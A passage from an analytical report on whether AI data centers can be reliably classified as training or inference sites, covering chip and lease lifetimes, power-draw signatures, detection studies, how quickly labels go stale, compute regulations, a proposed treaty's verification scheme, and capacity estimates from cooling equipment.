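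Operators also use new chips for inference right away. Abilene's GB200s were running inference before the campus was finished, and Amazon was serving customers on Trainium3 when it launched the chip. Lower inference costs explain why. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin's inference cost per token is about one-tenth of Blackwell's, and that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs to train a mixture-of-experts model. If those gains hold in practice, a company with a large inference bill would want Rubin for serving at least as much as for training.

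High rental prices do not show that older chips have moved to inference. Live in the Future attributes the rise in H100 prices to frontier developers needing more chips than suppliers could deliver, and those developers could be using them for training or inference. Depreciation schedules in company accounts do not show a move to inference either, because they cover how long a company expects to use a machine, not the work it will do. Older chips plausibly tend to move towards inference, but the age of a site's chips is weak evidence of its current use.

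### Which lifetimes could support a label

A "training" or "inference" label can stay accurate only as long as the factor that keeps the facility in that use lasts. The table compares four possible factors, using cases from this section and earlier ones.

| | How long it lasts | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 21.9 days for Beam's pretraining; about four weeks for its main RL campaign | The work on the chips assigned to it |
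| Lease | About three years for Anthropic's SpaceX deal; ten for its Amazon deal | The tenant, subject to cancellation |
| Chip | About a year as Nvidia's newest; five years or more in service | The kinds of work the hardware can do |
| Building | Nine years so far at Prometheus | Location and structure, with equipment open to change |

Individual jobs are the easiest to label as training or inference, but they end within weeks. A site can stay in one use for much longer if its operator keeps choosing similar jobs.

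A lease can end well before its stated term. As signed, the SpaceX agreement ran through May 2029, but either side could end it on 90 days' notice. Later agreements only delayed that right until early 2027. Musk has said that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight", and that it could reclaim the chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. If SpaceX took Colossus 1 back, it could use the site for training or serving, or lease it to another tenant.

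Even a firm lease determines only who the tenant is. Anthropic's ten-year deal with Amazon is long enough for two five-year generations of equipment. A building can last longer than that, but Prometheus and the former Electrolux site show how much an owner can change inside or around it. A building's age and size may suggest that it is a data center, but they don't show whether it is used for training or inference.

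A hall is most likely to keep the same use if it has specialised chips. A hall of Groq 3 LPUs could be used only for inference for the five years or so that the chips remain in service, while a GPU hall is not similarly limited to one use.

A lease could also justify labeling a site as inference if the tenant only ran models for others. Fireworks AI, the inference company that worked with Cursor, nearly fits this description. But it also helped generate the rollouts that Cursor used to train Composer 2, so a site rented for that work would count as an inference site only under the narrow definition of training.

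## What can be seen from outside, and how soon it goes out of date

Most outside evidence about a data center concerns its size. An owner has to build substations and cooling equipment in the open and apply for permits, but doesn't have to disclose what the chips are computing. Unless the operator allows measurements on the chips, an observer has to work out whether the site is used for training or inference from company statements or the electricity it draws.

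### Images, permits and company statements

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. None of them shows whether the chips are used for training or inference, because chips turn electricity into heat either way. A series of images can show when construction took place, and the cooling equipment can indicate capacity, but Colossus 1 barely changed in appearance when a new tenant took over.

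An air-quality permit for diesel generators lists their number and power, and permit applications sometimes include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner. But a site's power supply is a poor guide to whether it is used for training or inference. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta planned a 150-megawatt data center with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Because the cluster can run either training or inference, Meta sized the power supply for pretraining, the more demanding workload. A site that never trains a large model could have the same electrical equipment.

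The chips would be a better physical clue, since a hall of Groq 3 LPUs can only do inference. But they are indoors, and Epoch AI has no details of the hardware at most sites, so it estimates the chip type from what the owner had bought by the time the building opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations. This method is good enough for estimating capacity, but it can't show whether a particular hall received Google's training chips or its inference chips.

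Company statements are the only public source that often mentions what a facility is used for. Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the site or how much of it they use, because AI developers and cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret. Statements also go out of date. xAI reported running very large jobs at Colossus 1 but later moved its training elsewhere.

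### Why training and serving draw power differently

In synchronised pretraining, the whole cluster's power draw falls while the chips exchange gradients and rises when they resume computing. In serving, a chip draws more power during prefill than during generation, but requests arrive at different times, so the peaks and dips of different servers partly offset each other. The total draw mostly follows the daily cycle of customer demand.

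The difference grows with the size of the site. If the power of each of $M$ serving units fluctuates independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the total is $\sigma\sqrt{M}$. If the units fluctuate in lockstep, it is $\sigma M$, which is ten times as large for 100 units.

Patel, Choukse and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft Azure, measured the effect in the production clusters of a large cloud provider in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024). The equipment recorded the power draw of a whole row of racks every two seconds. During training, power draw changed within two seconds by up to 37.5% of provisioned power, the amount set aside for the machines, compared with at most 9% in a cluster that served interactive requests. Training peaked at 97% of provisioned power and inference at 79%.

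These results are dated, since the serving data come from the summer of 2023 and from servers with A100 GPUs. The swings are maximums, so typical ones were smaller. The exact numbers deserve less weight than the contrast between them, because *POLCA* (2023), a preprint of the same work, put the spare power of training clusters at about 10%, compared with 3% in the published paper.

The same mechanism operates in newer and much larger clusters. At Meta's site, Ardestani and colleagues report, swings reach the scale of the whole data center when a considerable majority of the GPUs work on a single pretraining job. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates how large they could get with H100s, which draw 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. Allowing for a power supply that is 90% efficient, the swing per GPU is

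$$\frac{700 - 100}{0.9} \approx 667 \text{ watts},$$

or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that every GPU drops from full power to idle at the same moment.

Training has no single characteristic frequency. The same paper reports swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every few tens of seconds, depending on the job. In a GPU trace from *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025), the main cycle took about 20 seconds.

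Average power draw is a weaker clue than swings in power draw. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026), a study of how request scheduling affects the power draw of inference, cites evidence that GPUs keep drawing a lot of power even when they have little visible work. A site running close to its power limit could therefore be training, serving or doing less work than its power draw suggests.

### Looking for training at the meter

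Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a facility's power supply could detect training. Their method looks for a regular rhythm in the power draw and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down, which happens in real training when a chip overheats or a network link gets congested.

The test used simulated data. At each simulated site, one main job took 90% of the peak power for AI work, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. When the operator did not try to hide anything, the method detected training in at least 96% of the five-minute recordings in which the main job was training. It wrongly flagged 1% of those in which the main job was inference.

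The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and at one every two seconds, the interval in the study by Patel and colleagues, it was no better than chance. Meta's power controller takes a reading every second and averages the readings over seven seconds. Operators' existing records may therefore be too coarse for this method, although the earlier study found that they can still contain large swings. Hourly electricity data would average out the swings entirely.

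I would treat the 96% as a reason to test the approach on real sites, not as an expected success rate. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of the simulation on published measurements, but they built the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against measured traces. They also searched only for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so an inspector would need a wider search and longer recordings to find a job with a 20-second cycle.

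A positive result would not prove that any weights changed. The method detects the rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that offline batch inference, or a pool of servers that only does prefill, may have a similar one. The simulated "inference" sites all contained some small training jobs, and the team set the alarm threshold so that these would rarely trigger it. A negative result therefore means, at best, that no training job dominates the site, which isn't enough for an agreement that sets its limit on training near zero.

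### Operators who smooth the load for the grid

Large power swings can damage electrical equipment and destabilise the grid, so operators have begun to remove them. Meta's software fills the dips by running calculations whose results nobody uses. According to Ardestani and colleagues, it eliminated the training pulses on a region-scale cluster and slowed the real work by less than 3%. These calculations can draw up to 800 watts per GPU, or 66 megawatts if all 83,000 GPUs ran them at once. Google's TPU compiler takes a similar approach and can reduce the fluctuations by 47%, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026).

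Batteries and other storage can do the same job without changes to the training software. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) combines filters with energy storage in the rack to keep power changes within grid limits. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), by the same group, describes a prototype with $3,500 in parts that powered a real training load. The prototype can handle only 10 kilowatts, less than a tenth of what one of the newest GPU racks needs.

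Grid operators may make smoothing more common. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes connection requirements that would limit the size of oscillations in a data center's power demand. Under such rules, a training site would draw power almost as steadily as a serving site, even if its operator had nothing to hide. A steady load would therefore not be evidence of inference, though large regular swings would still suggest synchronised work. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the energy storage and the chips, where the swings would still appear. This requires access to the site, and the meter can't detect swings that software has already removed.

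### Why one chip or one meter doesn't give a site's label

Measurements on the chips avoid some of these problems, if the operator allows them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a classifier that uses readings Nvidia GPUs already produce. It identified training with 98.2% accuracy across its full set of workloads, but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised ones, and it works only if the readings are genuine. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had called this kind of classification "likely difficult" if a state tries to defeat it, though more feasible if inspectors can temporarily see the code.

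Even a perfect reading describes only one chip during one job, so an inspector needs readings from many chips chosen at random to estimate the site's training share. If 18 of 100 such chips are training, the share for the whole site is probably between about 10% and 26%. Reading 100 adjacent chips would be much less informative, because large jobs occupy whole blocks of racks and the sample could easily come out at 0% or 100%.

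A power meter shows only the combined draw of all the chips on a campus. If the campus runs ten equal training jobs, each with its own rhythm, their swings partly cancel out, and the total varies by only about a third as much, relative to its size, as it would with one large job. Epoch AI's finding that final training runs take only a minority of developers' R&D compute suggests that a research campus could spend all its time changing model weights without the large swings that people associate with training.

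RL combines the two patterns. In Beam's largest configuration, 1,920 of 10,496 GPUs were training and the rest were generating rollouts. If the training GPUs swung as much as the training clusters that Patel and colleagues measured, and every GPU had the same power supply, the swing for the whole system would be

$$\frac{1{,}920}{10{,}496} \times 37.5\% \approx 6.9\%$$

of provisioned power. This is less than the 9% that they found in a cluster that did nothing but inference. The calculation mixes very different hardware and ignores the fluctuations of the rollout GPUs, so it is only an illustration. But an observer who judged by the size of the swings could easily mistake an RL campaign for serving.

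The daily cycle might help correct that mistake. Rollouts don't depend on when customers are awake, so an RL site should draw much the same power at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m. If all the GPUs alternate between generating and training, I also expect power to swing quickly during the training phase and fall slowly towards the end of each generation phase, as more GPUs wait for the longest response to finish. I base these predictions on how the jobs work, not on measurements.

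However, a site that serves users can also have a flat daily profile if its operator fills the quiet hours with training, as DeepSeek does. The more fully the operator uses its spare machines this way, the weaker the daily cycle that would identify serving.

*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes two possible futures for inference, in which it either stays on training campuses, close to large shared datasets, or spreads over many separate sites. In the first, one meter would record both training and inference. In the second, individual sites would be easier to label, but an observer would still need to know what normal inference looks like. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, generate power profiles for whole facilities from measurements of servers moving between prefill, generation and idleness. They developed the method for planning power supplies, but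 an observer could compare a site's actual demand with such a profile. A poor match would suggest that the site is doing other work, or just that its customers behave differently from those in the model.

### How fast a correct label ages

Suppose that an observer has somehow established a site's use. A simple model shows how quickly this knowledge loses value. Let the site switch between training and inference at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ switches a year in either direction. After time $t$, the label is correct if the number of switches since the observation is even (zero, two, four and so on). Adding up the probabilities of those numbers gives

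$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\left(1 + \frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2!} + \frac{(\lambda t)^4}{4!} + \dots\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + e^{-2\lambda t}\right).$$

The original observation may also be wrong. If it is correct with probability $q$, the formula becomes

$$P(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (2q - 1)\,e^{-2\lambda t}\right).$$

| Average rate of switching | Reliability of the observation | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
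|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in five years | 100% | 95% | 91% | 84% |
| Once in five years | 95% | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| Once a year | 100% | 80% | 68% | 57% |
| Once a year | 95% | 77% | 67% | 56% |
| Four times a year | 100% | 57% | 51% | 50% |

An old observation that is only 50% likely to still be correct is no better than a coin toss. At one switch a year, a perfect observation stays at least 90% reliable for about 41 days, and one that was 95% reliable when made does so for about 21. A 5% chance of initial error therefore roughly halves how long the label meets that standard, but after six months it makes almost no difference to the label's reliability.

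A site can switch between training and inference and then switch back between two checks without being detected. If two perfect observations a time $t$ apart give the same answer, the probability that the site never switched between them is $1/\cosh(\lambda t)$, where $\lambda$ is the average switching rate. With six months between checks, this probability is 89% at one switch a year and below 1% at one switch a month.

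Training sites may also switch to inference more readily than inference sites switch to training, since a pretraining site is easier to convert to serving than the reverse. If training sites switched at an average rate of once a year and inference sites once every four years, a correct training label would have a 63% chance of being right six months later, and a correct inference label a 91% chance. These rates are invented, but they show why using a single expiry date for both labels could be a mistake.

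Nobody has measured $\lambda$. Colossus 1 changed use once in its first 21 months of operation, which would suggest a rate of about 0.6 a year, but a single event is consistent with any rate from one switch in about 70 years to three a year. The site is also famous partly because it changed use, so it probably overstates the rate for an average campus.

The rate is unlikely to be constant, because switches happen when a training run finishes, a lease begins or a new cluster opens. An observer who knows these dates can make better estimates than the formula. A developer that has just finished pretraining on a site will probably start RL or something else there within days, even if the site looked stable the month before.

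The model fails for sites with daily cycles. A site that runs inference by day and trains by night switches about 730 times a year, so under the formula any label would be useless within a day. But an observation at noon would predict the site's use at noon the next week very well, and its use at midnight very badly. An observer of such a site needs readings spread over the whole day, and a training share is more useful than a label.

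## Which rules need the distinction, and whether a site can carry it

Labelling a site as training or inference matters for regulation only if a rule depends on the label. Most existing rules on AI computing apply to a model, a chip or a cluster, and those stay the same when an operator switches a site from inference to training. The main exception is a treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Led by the United States and China, it would ban large training runs but let existing models keep running. Its inspectors would have to know what the chips in every large facility are doing.

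| Rule | What it applies to | Status | If a site switched to training overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, reports on models above $10^{26}$ operations | A model | Revoked in January 2025 | Same duties |
| The same order, reports on large clusters | A cluster's capacity | Revoked in January 2025 | Same duties |
| The same order, reports on foreign cloud customers | A customer's job | Revoked in January 2025 | The cloud company has to notice the new job |
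| EU AI Act, systemic-risk presumption above $10^{25}$ FLOP | A model | In force | Same duties, but outside checks could miss the run |
| California's frontier AI law | A model and its developer | In force since January 2026 | Same duties |
| US controls on chip exports to China | A chip and its destination | In force, on changing terms | Same licence, but the reason for granting it may no longer hold |
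| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | A training run | Proposal | A banned run may have begun |

### Rules that follow the model

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer that spread the run over three sites, or moved it halfway through, would still have to file the same report. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the developer then has extra duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. *Beyond Training* lists this threshold as in force in September 2026.

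California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, defines the models it covers by training compute too.

These laws depend on a definition of training, but not on classifying sites as training or inference. If a campus only generates rollouts, whether its computation counts towards a model's total depends on the law's wording and on where the rollouts went. The site's classification doesn't show where they went, but the developer's records can.

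Site labels could still matter if a regulator used them to check developers' reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them. A regulator might therefore watch the large sites for undeclared runs. At the rate assumed earlier for H100-class chips (40% of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second), 100,000 of them would reach the EU threshold in

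$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{5} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 250{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.9 \text{ days},$$

and $10^{26}$ in 29 days. A regulator who checked such a site in January and again in July could correctly call it an inference site both times and miss the whole run.

### Rules on clusters, chips and customers

The order's cluster rule did apply to facilities. It required reports on any cluster in a single data center with networking above 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations per second "for training AI", which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. "For training AI" described what the cluster could do, so an owner who used all of it to serve customers would still have had to report it. If the rule had survived until 2026, Colossus 1 would have been well above the threshold both before and after Anthropic began using it.

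US export controls apply to chips. They set performance thresholds but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, include no means of verifying how a buyer uses a chip after the sale. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fall below the October 2023 thresholds. It has about 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic but slightly more memory bandwidth, which suits token-by-token generation, so people commonly described it as an inference chip.

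US policy on the H20 changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the government began requiring a licence to export it to China, and Nvidia said the requirement also covered chips matching the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. During the summer the government agreed to grant licences. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic performance and suits both training and inference. These decisions didn't consistently separate training chips from inference chips.

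Such a line would have been weak anyway. A cluster of 100,000 H20s can do arithmetic about as fast as 15,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak, it could do the amount of computing used in Beam's pretraining in a little over six days, if its network could support the run. A buyer who switched from serving to training wouldn't violate any limit on the chip's specifications, and the exporting country couldn't easily get the chips back.

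Rules about customers come closer to needing workload classification. The same executive order called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. A cloud company can't do that by labeling its data centers, because one building may hold hundreds of customers' jobs. It has to add up each customer's use over time, and it can still miss a large training run if the customer splits the work between companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, could in theory be disguised as 58 separate jobs of $10^{22}$ FLOP. Cloud companies would have to compare records to detect such a run, even if every site involved were labeled correctly.

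### A treaty that allows inference

The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and RL. It would ban runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a third of what Beam's pretraining took. The limit for post-training, which includes any further training of existing models, is $10^{23}$ FLOP. Developers would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP that fall within these limits. These figures are the drafters' best guesses, and the drafters say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

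Countries would have to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose that size partly because 16 H100s, running 8-bit calculations at half their peak rate, would take two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass $10^{23}$ FLOP in 42 minutes and $10^{24}$ in about seven hours, so a correct label could become useless overnight.

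For this reason, the draft provides for continuous checks of how each declared cluster uses its chips instead of relying on labels. The checks would use methods such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the operator's declared work. If these don't give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off. So the treaty depends heavily on telling training from inference, but inspectors would do this for jobs on particular chips and never have to classify a whole site.

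A site's history has a minor role. Scher and colleagues suggest that data centers previously used to train frontier models might need closer monitoring, because they could contribute most to a banned training run. Inspectors who misjudged a site's history would still monitor it, though too much or too little.

Two inspectors with complete records of every chip could still disagree about whether a developer had broken the treaty, because the draft includes RL in its definition of a training run but leaves unclear whether the arithmetic for generating rollouts counts towards the limit. If the weight updates in an RL campaign take $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and rollout workers process $k$ tokens for every token the trainer uses, the total with rollouts included is $(k + 3)/3$ times as much. At $k = 1$ that is $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which is within the post-training limit, but at $k = 3$ it is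 $1.2 \times 10^{23}$, which is over.

### Is "training or inference site?" a well-posed question?

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has exactly one solution and small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in that solution. For a site's label, the inputs are when the site is observed and how training is defined. The table applies these conditions to the invented campus from the start of the report and to three other kinds of site.

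| Site | Does an answer exist? | Is there only one? | Small change in time | Small change in definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed campus, 30% weight updates | Yes | No | Can flip within hours | Flips |
| Site that only generates rollouts | Yes | No | Holds for weeks | Flips |
| GPU site that has served users for years | Yes | No | Past record holds, next week may not | Holds |
| Hall of inference-only chips | Yes | Nearly | Holds for the life of the chips | Mostly holds |

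The hours on the mixed campus can be totaled, so an answer exists, but the campus's design and purpose point to training while its present use points to inference. Classifying it by present use, with a 50% threshold, gives a single answer, "inference", but that answer is easy to reverse. If the definition also counts rollouts and synthetic data as training, the training share rises from 30% to 75%. Even without that change, the share passes 50% if the operator moves a little over 20,000 of the 100,000 chips to pretraining.

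The rollout-only site is steadier over time, since an RL campaign like Beam's lasts about four weeks. But a change of definition affects it most, because its training share is zero if only weight updates count and 100% if rollouts count too. Measurements on the chips can't settle which figure is right, because the disagreement is about what "training" should mean.

The last two sites show why years of dedicated use can be misleading. A GPU site has served customers since it opened, but its operator could start a training job tonight. A hall of Groq 3 LPUs couldn't switch to large-scale pretraining. Only its purpose could change, if the owner used it to generate training data.

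Where a rule draws its line also affects which sites are hard to classify, though some always are. If the line is just above zero training, as it might be in a treaty, the mixed campus is easy to classify because it remains a training site until the operator stops nearly every training job. The long-serving GPU site becomes hard to classify, because a single training job is enough to change its label.

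Even if a rule specified the measurement period, the threshold and what counts as training, an outside observer might be unable to tell a site that generates training rollouts around the clock from one that serves customers in many time zones.

A few specialised halls can therefore be classified as mainly training or mainly inference. For other sites, the classification holds only for a stated period and under a stated definition. Individual jobs are easier to classify. For example, whether a set of chips changed a model's weights between noon and one o'clock has one answer, which does not change later.

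### The case for classifying the work

Scher and Thiergart show how such answers could support an agreement without a site label. Inspectors would keep an account of a facility's chip-hours and verify as many of them as they could. The facility would count as compliant if the unverified hours were too few for a banned run, so inspectors would not need to verify all of its work.

However, the permitted gap is small at a large site. In 30 days, 100,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of peak can do about $10^{26}$ FLOP. To rule out a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but 1% of that. To rule out a run of $10^{23}$ FLOP, they would have to account for all but 0.1%. Over a year, the permitted gaps shrink to about a twelfth of these percentages, because a patient developer could add up small amounts of hidden work. But unexplained chip-hours scattered across a site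 are hard to combine into one run, so the inspectors' task is somewhat easier than these percentages suggest.

Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits especially promising for keeping such chips apart. They describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The group could answer text requests, but it couldn't exchange gradients with other groups quickly enough to join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but not access to the operator's code.

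The best objection is that rollouts need less bandwidth than gradients. If each of the 128 chips generates 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the group has to send only about 1 MB per second. If its link were that slow in both directions, a compressed RL update for a model of Beam's size, about 19 to 31 GB, would take five to nine hours to arrive, and the rollouts would fall far behind the trainer. With a limit of 1 Gbit/s, the update would take about two and a half to four minutes, while a full set of gradients would still take over two hours. So a limit that stops distributed pretraining could leave the group free to do most of the work in an RL campaign. To prevent that, inspectors would have to set the limit close to what text traffic needs, and even that might not stop RL on a much smaller model.

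*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes future hardware that could verifiably report how much computing a job used and which chips it connected, and could limit the number of chips that work together. The paper treats resistance to tampering by states as an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and four more years to deploy them widely. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They think countries could retrofit chips within one or two years if they were already tracking them. Until such controls are in place, their plan depends on people inside the buildings.

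### Whether the boundary will last

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary" for two reasons. First, capability may come increasingly from inference and modest fine-tuning, which a rule on large training runs would miss. Second, training and inference may come to look alike in the measurements that classifiers use.

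These problems call for different remedies. If training and inference come to look alike in measurements such as power draw, inspectors need better access. The code or the chip's memory could still reveal which job changes weights, so a rule could keep the distinction if it allowed more intrusive inspections. If capability gains shift to inference, a rule that targets training would miss them even if inspectors classified every chip correctly.

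Distributed training could weaken the boundary between training and inference, according to the paper. It reports that start-ups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and it describes one system that synchronised its machines only every 38 minutes. Limits on networking become less useful if such methods keep improving, though the paper says it is unclear whether they can keep up with the largest models.

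Scher and colleagues respond to this threat by proposing to prohibit or control research on distributed training that could escape the monitored facilities, and research that greatly reduces the computing a model needs. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three, and inspectors would be looking for single machines. The plan therefore depends on the research restrictions. They also make it far more demanding than a rule about what data centers may do, because countries would have to monitor researchers as well as chips.

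### When inference adds capability

The argument that inference makes the line less important predates both 2026 papers. *Beyond Training* cites Sara Hooker, who argues that training thresholds ignore gains made after training, and Pistillo and Villalobos, who list heavy use of inference as one of four ways around a threshold. A developer can use more inference by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and picking the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only $10^{24}$ FLOP of training with enough extra inference. These figures are illustrative, and the paper doesn't measure how much inference it takes to replace a given amount of training.

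A common reply is that a developer pays for training once but pays for extra inference with every question. The force of the reply depends on how many questions there are. Suppose that the smaller model has 20 billion active parameters, writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and makes 100 attempts at each question. One question then takes

$$2 \times 20 \times 10^{9} \times 10{,}000 \times 100 = 4 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP}.$$

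The $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP saved in training is enough to answer about 2.5 billion questions. A public service that answers a billion such questions a day would use it up in two and a half days, while a government with a million hard research problems would use 0.04% of it. The compute needed for inference therefore limits a mass-market company much more than the state that a treaty is supposed to restrain.

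A better reply is that extra inference needs an already capable model. A ban on large training runs would prevent the development of better models, and the gains from longer reasoning on existing models might run out. Scher and colleagues rely on a similar argument. They acknowledge the rise of inference scaling but think the agreement they propose would probably be sufficient if countries adopted it soon.

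According to *Beyond Training*, regulating only training gives similar coverage to regulating only inference for some kinds of control, such as identifying customers or counting their usage. This holds if the activity of concern happens mostly at the regulated stage and developers can't replace much of one kind of computing with the other. When they can, regulating either stage alone leaves a way around the rule, and controls based on the hardware that both stages use become more important. Samar Ansari wrote both this paper and the April taxonomy, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that the boundary is weakening.

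The paper's own findings are also the best argument for training rules. It rates twenty ways of governing inference, and against a state that runs models on its own servers, none is adequate and only three give even partial protection. The ratings are Ansari's judgements, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. If they are roughly right, a treaty that gave up the training boundary would have nothing ready to replace it. Monitoring inference would also intrude on people who have nothing to do with developing AI, whereas a check on a training run affects mainly the developer. *Beyond Training* compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance.

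Keeping a rule on training is reasonable on this evidence, as long as nobody treats permitted inference as harmless. Scher and colleagues say an agreement would have to control both training and inference if a trained model could cause catastrophic harm through inference or automate much of AI research. They judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously meet the second condition. That judgement needs to be repeated for each new generation of models. If it no longer holds, inspectors could prove that every chip on a campus was doing inference and still not know whether the models running there were being used to design their successors.

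## Tracking capacity instead of use

A regulator who can't rely on a site's use label can track capacity instead, recording how much AI computing the site can do without specifying what the computing is used for. Independent researchers already do this for many of the largest AI data centers, and their estimates are the same whether the chips train models or answer customers.

### From cooling units to H100-equivalents

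Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how much computing can go on inside. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit in satellite images, counts the units and measures their fans. It then estimates the capacity of each unit with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas give the power of the computing equipment (IT power) and of the whole facility:

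$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

$$\text{facility power} = \text{IT power} \times \text{peak PUE}$$

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's maximum power divided by the maximum power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

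For example, a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimates the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, the towers could cool about 191 MW of computing equipment.

The next step is to work out how many chips that power could run, and how fast they are:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{chip power} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

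$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server as the accelerators. The IT overhead, about 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. The number $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ is the peak rate of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rate because it believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit arithmetic. It estimates that Google's recent chips provide about 1,009 H100e per megawatt, so if the Omaha building held only a typical mix of them, it would have about 193,000 H100e.

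Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 200 MW, the true figure is probably between 143 and 280 MW. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, then learned that it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

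The factor of 1.4 applies only to power, and guessing the type of chip adds further error. Based on Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, 100 MW can run about 69,000 H100s or about 48,000 B200s, which have the computing capacity of about 121,000 H100s. An observer who mistook one chip for the other would misjudge the facility's computing capacity by a factor of nearly 1.8.

Rules that use H100e also have to specify the number format. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues defines the unit by 16-bit arithmetic. A chip that is no faster at 8 bits than at 16 would count for twice as much under the draft as on Epoch AI's scale.

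On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had estimated that the 13 large American sites it then tracked made up about 15% of the global total. Sites under 100 MW probably account for much of the missing capacity. Large sites can be missed too, since Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Even when Epoch AI knows a site's capacity well, it often can't tell who uses the site.

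### What a site could train

A capacity estimate can be turned into an upper bound on the training a site could do. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, the Memphis site that Anthropic took over from xAI, has a peak of $5.46 \times 10^{20}$ 8-bit operations per second. At an assumed 30% utilisation, 90 days of training would come to

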